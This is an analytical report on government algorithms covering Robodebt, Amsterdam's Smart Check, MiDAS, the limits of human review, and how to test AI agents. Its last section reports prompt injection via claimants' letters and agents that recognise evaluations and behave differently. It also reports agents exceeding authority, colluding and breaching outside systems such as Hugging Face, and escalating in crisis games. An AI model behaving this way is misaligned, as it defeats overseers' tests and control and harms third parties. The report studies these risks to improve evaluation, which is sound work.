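The governing Labor Party voted against the bill, and Rae promised his own form of human oversight instead (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). His alternative, a review route for exceptional circumstances, should open in January 2027. The government also expects to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of 2027.

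The bill still has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. A Senate committee has also urged the government to change the law so that clinicians can override the algorithms, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. But an override would not increase the amount of care available. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, and if the number of places stays the same, moving one person up the queue moves others down.

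### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more care than the Dutch tax administration or either Australian department. When someone applies to the city for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the file to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would replace the caseworker in choosing which files to investigate. According to one internal projection, it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

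The Pulitzer Center's account comes from journalists who obtained and tested several versions of the model. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so officials could see what had raised a score.

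The model learned from the results of 3,400 earlier investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that such data can carry old biases into a new model. The data also has a gap like the one in the New York bail records, because the city knew the truth only about people officials had chosen to investigate.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents welfare recipients, persuaded the city after three meetings to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate".

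Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. He may have been right, but the council's argument did not depend on fear. When so few applications are fraudulent, most of the people flagged are honest, as with the housing benefit screen.

In May 2022 the city tested its first model and found serious bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Its inputs didn't include nationality or gender, but presumably included other characteristics associated with them.

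The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few sponsors do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. This may help explain the model's behaviour. If caseworkers had often investigated Dutch applicants on weak grounds, the training data would contain many Dutch files without errors. A model trained on that data would rate people with similar files as safe and others as comparatively risky. The city did not establish that this was the cause, but it shows how a model trained on officials' work can end up with the opposite bias.

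To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western and 100 Western applicants, with errors in 60 of the non-Western files and 40 of the Western ones. If each non-Western file with errors counts as 0.83 of a file and each Western one as 1.25, the weighted total is about 50 for each group. The model is then less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of error. After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch people at equal rates, and in internal tests it appeared 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

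Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equality between two large groups could hide discrimination within them. If the model checked 100 honest applicants from each of four groups and wrongly flagged 15 Dutch men, 5 Dutch women, 5 migrant men and 15 migrant women, the rate would be 10% for Dutch people, migrants, men and women alike. An auditor who compared only those rates would find no bias, even though migrant women were wrongly flagged three times as often as migrant men. The city could check this combination of sex and migration background, but with more characteristics the groups soon become too small to compare reliably.

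### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam had chosen one definition of fairness, which was that honest people from different groups should face the same risk of a wrongful investigation. That is a reasonable choice, but it rules out others. Suppose a screen has the same error rates for two groups of 1,000 applicants, and one group has twice as many faulty files:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
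| Faulty files | 30 | 60 |
| Right flags (60% of faulty files) | 18 | 36 |
| Wrong flags (10% of correct files) | 97 | 94 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 28% |

An honest applicant in either group has a 10% chance of being flagged. But a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in group A, and if investigators treat all flags alike, a larger share of the households they visit in group A than in the other group will have done nothing wrong.

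The developers could try to make flags equally likely to be right in both groups. If they found a way to catch the same 18 faulty files in group A with only 47 wrong flags, about 28% of flags would be right in each group. But an honest applicant in group B would still have a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with about 5% in group A. Members of group B could fairly complain that the city was treating honest people differently because others in their group had made more mistakes.

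Better programming can't remove this conflict. A score cannot satisfy both kinds of fairness except in special cases, such as when the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Two 2016 papers, one by Alexandra Chouldechova and the other by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved versions of this result. A city therefore has to decide which unfairness matters more. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, thought this was a political decision, but she learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

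The example also assumes that the city knows how many files are faulty in each group. As with the two districts in the housing benefit example, the difference between the groups may partly reflect where investigators looked, so the city would need to check random files in both groups whichever definition it chose.

### The pilot and the cancellation

Amsterdam described Smart Check publicly in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The city claimed there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at identifying which files deserved investigation. The city had completed several impact assessments, including the IAMA, the Dutch human rights assessment. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.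 According to the entry, the pilot ran from April to July 2023.

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while caseworkers reviewed the same files. The model was supposed to reduce the number of people under investigation, but it flagged more. It was no better than the caseworkers at finding files that deserved scrutiny. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked.

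Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The new applicants may have differed from the people caseworkers had investigated in earlier years, so a correction fitted to the old files may not have worked for them. Chance may also have played a part. If the Participation Council's figure of 3% was right, only about 48 of the 1,600 applications were fraudulent, and that is very few cases for comparing how well the model worked in different groups.

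De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve Smart Check, but could not rule out that it discriminated. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such bias.

The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is less than a quarter of the savings it had expected in one year, and far less than the Robodebt settlement. Testing on this scale was affordable, although IJmker and a colleague thought the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

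When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers whose bias it had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found it hard to accept that the decision left a biased process in place. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare work but has postponed it several times. A supporter of the first position could reasonably complain that the city held the algorithm to a standard its caseworkers had failed to meet, with no consequences for them.

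Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council had always thought the existing process discriminated, and did not accept that a better way of choosing suspects would fix it. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly identified would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

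### Sorting the causes

Officials disregarded warnings about some of these harms, and a test that nobody ran would have revealed others. The table sorts the main causes by what it would have taken to find them.

| Kind of cause | Case | What went wrong | Who knew, or how to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and ignored | Robodebt | Income averaging was unlawful | DSS's lawyers, in November 2014 |
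| Foreseen and ignored | Aged-care tool | Assessors could not correct a bad result | Officials who removed the override |
| Findable but not sought | Robodebt | Averaging created false debts | Old files with payslips |
| Findable but not sought | Childcare benefits | Foreign nationality raised the risk score | A list of the algorithm's inputs |
| Findable but not sought | Childcare benefits | A small gap in the evidence led to full repayment | Following one wrong flag to its end |
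| Findable but not sought | Aged-care tool | Nobody knew how often the results were clinically wrong | Blind comparison with assessors on old files |
| Visible only in live use | Smart Check | The corrected model failed on new applicants | The pilot |

Some of these classifications are open to dispute. The tax officials who chose nationality as an input knew they had done so, even if nobody examined its effects. Detecting Smart Check's failure required current applications, but perhaps not a live pilot. A shadow run with random checks might have exposed it before any flag reached an investigator, although even random checks burden the people chosen.

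The table supports the case for assessment first, because people could have found the causes of the greatest harm without predicting how a complicated machine would behave. A lawyer could have found one by reading a statute, and an analyst could have found another with simple arithmetic. But assessment would not have been enough to stop Robodebt, because a department had the right answer in writing and the scheme still went ahead.

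Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Journalists and commissions search the files of failed projects and nearly always find somebody who objected. Officials also receive objections to projects that turn out well, but people soon forget those. A government could measure how reliable such warnings are by recording every written objection before a launch, then checking two years later how many had come true.

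## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Amsterdam planned to have an employee check each of Smart Check's flags before anyone investigated the applicant, and Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision for riskier systems. Both rely on human review, meaning that an official checks the machine's output and can change it. Australia's aged-care assessors don't provide this kind of review because they can't change the result. A government can use an imperfect system fairly safely if reviewers catch most of its mistakes, but if they rarely do, review adds delay and gives people the false impression that someone has considered their case.

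Most rules assume that human review works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider other information. Green found that such policies rarely cite evidence that review protects anyone. He interpreted the research as showing that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them.

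### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An officer may act on a wrong output despite evidence against it, for example by refusing a tenant whose payslips are in order. She may also miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Green cites a study of London police using live facial recognition, who judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that would have been right, often after seeing it fail. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

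An officer may also accept an output she doesn't trust. If she has to review 60 proposed refusals in a seven-hour day, she has seven minutes for each, which isn't enough time to telephone an employer. She may also have to defend an override to her manager and take the blame if it turns out badly, whereas she can agree with the machine without explaining why. Polish job-centre clerks gave both reasons for seldom correcting their computer. Training officers to recognise automation bias would do little about either problem.

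Reviewers may also follow the machine mainly when its advice matches their prejudices, which is known as selective adherence. Two scholars tested for this in the Netherlands by asking people to assess teachers. Each participant saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, with 904, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

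The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That alertness may not last. The experiments also only compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert. If people defer too readily to both, the comparison shows no automation bias, but wrong predictions still get through.

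### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with people who make such choices for a living, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account when grading applicants, and the "fair" AI did not.

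Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the person they picked had done well. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the second group followed the fair AI.

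Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. They absorbed some of the AI's bias even though they rejected much of its useful advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades.

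Participants' personal preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. This supports a weaker claim than Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and it does not show that AI increased the effect of prejudice. The experiment was also artificial, since it used an adding task instead of a real job and participants could not talk to the applicants. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described themselves as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to be told when to override the AI and whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases.

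### A randomized trial in a bail court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithmic advice to judges in real hearings. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person without payment. In randomly chosen hearings, the judge saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from the person's age and criminal history.

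The judge's decisions differed from the machine's recommendation in 30% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and in about 25% of the 948 cases where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but the share of mistakes stayed the same. A mistake means demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releasing without payment someone who then missed court or was involved in a new crime.

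Nobody can observe how a person who had to pay cash would have behaved if released without payment, but random assignment still lets researchers estimate how the score changes the number of needless cash demands. Suppose 70 of every 100 people arrested would behave well if released without payment. The researchers don't know this number, but it should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 60 of these 70 people without payment when given the score and 58 when not, the judge has demanded cash needlessly from 10 people with the score and 12 without it. The difference would still be two if the true number were 80.

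The researchers estimated that the recommendation would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone, mainly because it would have demanded cash from more people who didn't need it. A language model also did worse than the judge. An algorithm beat most judges in the New York bail study, but that study compared them at the same release rate, whereas the Wisconsin recommendation depended on a cutoff that made it harsher than the judge. A score can rank people well and still lead to bad recommendations if someone sets the cutoff badly, so the trial provides little evidence about how a more sophisticated model with a better cutoff would perform.

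An unchanged average can also hide changes for particular groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed earlier data from the trial, found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research that includes other courts, concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that researchers still know little about how different judges respond to it.

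### Screeners who noticed a faulty score

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a glitch miscalculated some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

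When the screen displayed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the glitch had lowered the score, and about 30% if it had not. They seem to have recognised real risk. Social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The county labelled the highest-scoring cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Even so, screeners investigated only 66% of labelled cases, and 57% of those labelled only because of the glitch. Some of the families in this last group may have needed a visit anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of all the calls in the study.

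De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. Screeners had heard the call, could look up the county's records and had time to do it. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read the records, which a screener who joined later might not. The study tested whether people could correct faulty inputs, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a family. To notice that, a screener has to forecast better than the model, which the bail studies suggest is rarer.

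### Reviewing what a language model writes

A language model can make review harder by replacing the material that the reviewer would have read. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarised asylum interviews for caseworkers. It saved them about 23 minutes a case, partly because they read less of the original interview. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. A caseworker who reads only the summary can't notice that it left out a threat the applicant described, and reading the whole transcript to check would take up much of the time saved.

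There is little experimental evidence yet on how often officials catch such errors, but a trial with doctors gives some indication. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan written cases and advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in some cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI, so training evidently did not fully protect them. The trial was small, and an official who can consult a colleague might do better.

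### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan offers an unusual comparison between software acting alone and software with human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment claims and set penalties. It settled some cases by itself and passed others to an investigator. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a re-examination of 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

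| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Findings later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators may have prevented many wrong findings. But cases were not assigned to them at random, so the ones they received may have been easier to prove. Even when a person was involved, more than 40% of findings were overturned.

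The main reason was that investigators relied on the same bad evidence as the software. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), from halfway through the re-examination, covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%). In 72% of these reversals, it had originally averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter, the same mistake that Robodebt made with annual income. Without the reversals due to averaging, the rate would have been about 13%. An investigator who saw only the averaged figure could examine a file carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

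In most reversals, the agency still found that people had received money they weren't entitled to, but decided they had not intended to cheat. Fraud depends on intent, which a wage record can't show but an investigator could at least ask the claimant about.

The final error rate for MiDAS software alone was 85%. Many accounts give 93%, but that figure comes from a partial review of cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported before the agency had finished. The false accusations ruined people's finances. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, some of whom waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement.

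### Medicare's clinicians

WISeR, a current American pilot, requires human review only for refusals. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to get approval first. Under WISeR, doctors in six states must request approval for certain procedures or accept a review before payment. The pilot covers services delivered from 15 January 2026, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Private companies use AI to screen the requests, and a licensed clinician must sign any refusal.

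In Texas, the companies approved about 62% of requests at first submission and 84% after review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The increase may have come from clinicians correcting the software or from doctors sending missing paperwork. To tell the two apart, CMS would have to publish how often clinicians approved requests that the software had proposed refusing. It would also need independent doctors to check a sample of the refusals that clinicians signed.

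Requiring a signature only for refusals protects patients more than it protects public money. In this respect the pilot resembles the rule that Brennan and colleagues proposed for Australia. But a mistake can do harm even if someone later corrects it. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* describes figures hospitals gave to Congress that indicate patients were waiting longer for care. Hospitals generally dislike prior approval because it delays their payments, so CMS should check these figures against its own.

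Clinicians may also face pressure to agree with the software. CMS announced before the pilot that it would pay the companies a share of the spending they prevent. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that CMS and one of the companies, Humata, declined to disclose how Humata's algorithm worked or the financial terms it had negotiated. A clinician's signature is weak evidence that a refusal was medically justified if her employer earns more from refusals.

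### When review makes decisions more accurate

Reviewers can catch most of the machine's mistakes and still make the results worse, because they also overturn correct recommendations. Suppose the council's housing benefit software recommends a decision on each of 400 applications and gets 40 wrong. Officers correct 24 of the 40 but also overturn 18 of the 360 right recommendations, leaving 34 mistakes, a small improvement. If the software had got only 20 wrong, officers working at the same rates would have corrected 12 and overturned 19 of the 380 right ones, leaving 27 mistakes, 7 more than without review.

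Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and *d* the share of right recommendations that they overturn. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*d*. Reviewers therefore have to be better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones as the machine becomes more accurate. This may be why so many bail judges did harm by overriding an accurate algorithm, while Michigan's investigators could improve on software that was usually wrong. If one kind of mistake is much worse than another, though, an authority might accept more mistakes overall in return for fewer evictions.

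Reviewers are more likely to improve decisions if they have information that the machine lacked or misread. Allegheny's screeners had heard the caller, but Michigan's investigators often had only the averaged wages. Reviewers also need time to use that information, and authority to act on it without risking their careers. If a council lets officers telephone employers but judges them by the number of files they close, they don't have time to make the calls.

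An authority should also measure how often reviewers override the machine, although this rate alone has limited value. If officers override 1% of recommendations and the machine gets 10% wrong, they catch at most a tenth of its mistakes. A high rate is harder to interpret. The Wisconsin judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations but made no fewer mistakes than when deciding without them.

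### Planting known errors

The council can test its officers before launch by planting errors. It takes 400 old applications whose correct outcomes it has established and attaches a wrong recommendation to 40 of them. The officers know that the council runs such tests, but not which files contain an error. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether staff notice.

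A second group of officers should decide the same applications without seeing the software's recommendations. If they make 30 mistakes and the officers who saw the recommendations make 34, the council would do better to have its officers decide without the software. Comparing the reviewed decisions only with the software's own decisions would miss this, because the software makes 40 mistakes alone and review would seem to help.

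The choice of errors matters as much as their number. Some should be easy to spot from the file, such as a misread payslip. Others should take a telephone call to detect, or reproduce faults in the data, such as wages averaged over a quarter. If officers miss all the averaging errors, the council needs to show them applicants' weekly wages, because telling them to be more careful won't help. To test for selective adherence, the council can attach the same wrong refusal to files that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare how often officers accept it.

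The test must also resemble real work. Officers will look harder if they expect an error in every tenth file than if they expect one in every hundred, so the council should plant errors at about the rate at which the software makes them. It should also give officers the usual seven minutes per file. Forty errors, like the 30 or so faulty applications in the council's pilot, give only a rough catch rate, so the council may need a larger test. It should repeat the test after launch, when officers may have grown used to agreeing with the software. Someone should then remove each planted error before it can affect a tenant.

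Neither European law nor Dutch guidance requires human reviewers to catch a minimum share of the machine's errors. Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one even after the researchers had warned them, which gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A public authority could do all this and still not know what share of errors its officers catch.

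The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance pays more attention to the workplace. Its consultation draft covered human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, and distinguished real oversight from symbolic oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. The final version requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only the data the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Michigan's investigators would have needed data on weekly wages to meet that standard.

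Before an agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, Green would require it to publish evidence that the proposed review works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions, and then to obtain public approval. Tests with planted errors could supply much of that evidence. If officers failed, the agency could give them better information or more time and test them again, but it could no longer defend the system by pointing out that a person signs every decision.

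## Do tests before launch predict what AI agents do in government?

A council can test a tool that screens housing benefit applications by running old applications through it and counting the mistakes. Suppose the council then buys an agent that resolves doubtful claims by writing to the claimant's employer and acting on the reply. Old case files can only partly show how well the agent would do this, because the employer's reply depends on what the agent writes.

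### What changes with an agent

Small error rates can add up over a chain of actions. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a claim takes 20 steps, it would handle only about two-thirds of claims without a mistake (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. A capable agent may notice and correct its own mistake, which improves the result, or it may misread a letter at step 4 and suspend a payment because of it at step 9. The council therefore has to test whole runs, but an agent with three possible actions at each of ten steps could take 59,049 different paths.

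The model behind the agent also changes. When the supplier replaces it with a newer version, the council's test results apply to a model it no longer uses.

An agent also reads documents written by strangers. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text, so a sentence hidden in a tenant's or landlord's letter can work as an instruction. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against this and related attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A test before launch covers only the attacks that testers thought of, and a dishonest landlord can keep trying new ones after launch.

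Several agents can also cause a problem that none would cause alone. For example, a council's agent might suspend housing benefit whenever the tax office's agent reports irregular income, while the tax office's agent treats a suspended benefit as a sign of irregular income. Each agent would be working as intended, but a tenant's benefit could stay suspended indefinitely. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) put groups of AI agents in charge of shared resources such as a fishery. Most groups used up the resource, and even groups using the best model preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are now old and newer ones may cooperate better, but testing one agent at a time would not show whether they do.

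### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked them how likely each was to be a test. For a random pair, one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

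Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop covertly breaking rules, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert rule-breaking less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

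By early 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research had run preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misbehaviour, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. However, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much from the results about how the model would otherwise behave.

A passed test is weaker evidence when the agent can recognise tests. If an agent recognises a share *p* of test cases, exceeds its authority in a share *m* of the cases it believes are real, and never does so when it recognises a test, testers will measure a rate of (1 − *p*)*m*. Suppose the council's agent recognises 80% of tests and exceeds its authority in 5% of the cases it believes are real. Testers will measure 1%, although the rate in real use could be 5%. Running 100,000 more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but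 would not correct this error.

Passing a test is still fairly good evidence of skill. An agent that correctly calculates benefit payments for 1,000 test files must be able to do the calculation, whether or not it recognises the files as a test. Passing is much weaker evidence that the agent will stay within its instructions when nobody seems to be checking. Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse than it is, because an agent that thinks it is playing a game may do things it would not do if it thought the situation was real.

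### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

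The agents had plainly recognised that someone was scoring them, and in this case they behaved worse because of it. The incident also shows that an agent under test can harm outsiders if it gets past the barriers around it, whereas the council can't hurt anyone by running old applications through its screen. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, which the company blamed on misconfigured tests.

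The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) links OpenAI's September pause in training to incidents over the summer in which its agents probed US government websites. Nobody had deployed these agents to do government work, so a public body may have to protect its systems from other organisations' agents even if it uses none itself.

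*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on a simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of the company's safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs. A department that tested an agent built on the older model and then accepted an upgrade could have been relying on a rate less than a quarter of the new one.

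These incidents show that an agent may go beyond its task even if nobody tells it to, and that technical barriers can fail. But the figures don't predict how often a benefits agent would overstep, because the developers had set many of these agents hacking tasks and the institute had removed safeguards that ordinary users would have. A benefits agent would also have different tools and little reason to attack anything.

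Tests can also catch serious faults before the public uses a model. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A pass is less reassuring when models can recognise tests, but a failure of this kind can still be a good reason to stop a launch. A council should therefore ask its supplier for the results of tests the model failed as well as those it passed.

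### Crisis games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight simulated nations. All five models they tested sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in 21 nuclear crisis games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. GPT-5.2 mostly held back when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. It would have seemed cautious if tested only in open-ended games, but real crises often have deadlines.

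The models may have played to win, since no one could die. People also take risks in games, so a comparison with human players is useful. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts and language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices but also differed significantly, and the models' choices depended on their instructions. Governments can use such games better to find circumstances that change a model's behaviour than to estimate how often it would start a war.

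The same approach would work for less dramatic jobs. The council could test its agent on a month in which the tax office's records are down and a manager demands that it clear the backlog by Friday. If the agent checks claims properly in a quiet month but starts refusing incomplete ones under pressure, the council has found a fault that a random sample of old files might have missed.

### The United Arab Emirates

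On 23 April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The state news agency's report, *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (WAM, 2026), describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the new system. It also promised to introduce agents in phases, based on continuous assessment of their performance and impact.

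In May the UAE Cabinet chose the first services for citizens, residents and businesses, and told every ministry to form a team headed by its minister, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. The teams would set indicators for efficiency and productivity, Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) reports. More than 400 ministers and senior officials then met at a retreat where the government introduced its first agents for public services, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support as the first four uses, but it appeared on a small technology site and is weak evidence for this.

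In September the government introduced a system to advise the Cabinet. It has 32 AI assistants that assess policies and legislation, make recommendations to ministers and monitor how officials carry out decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Ministers still make the decisions, but if every proposal reaches them with the system's assessment attached, they may never hear an argument that the system leaves out.

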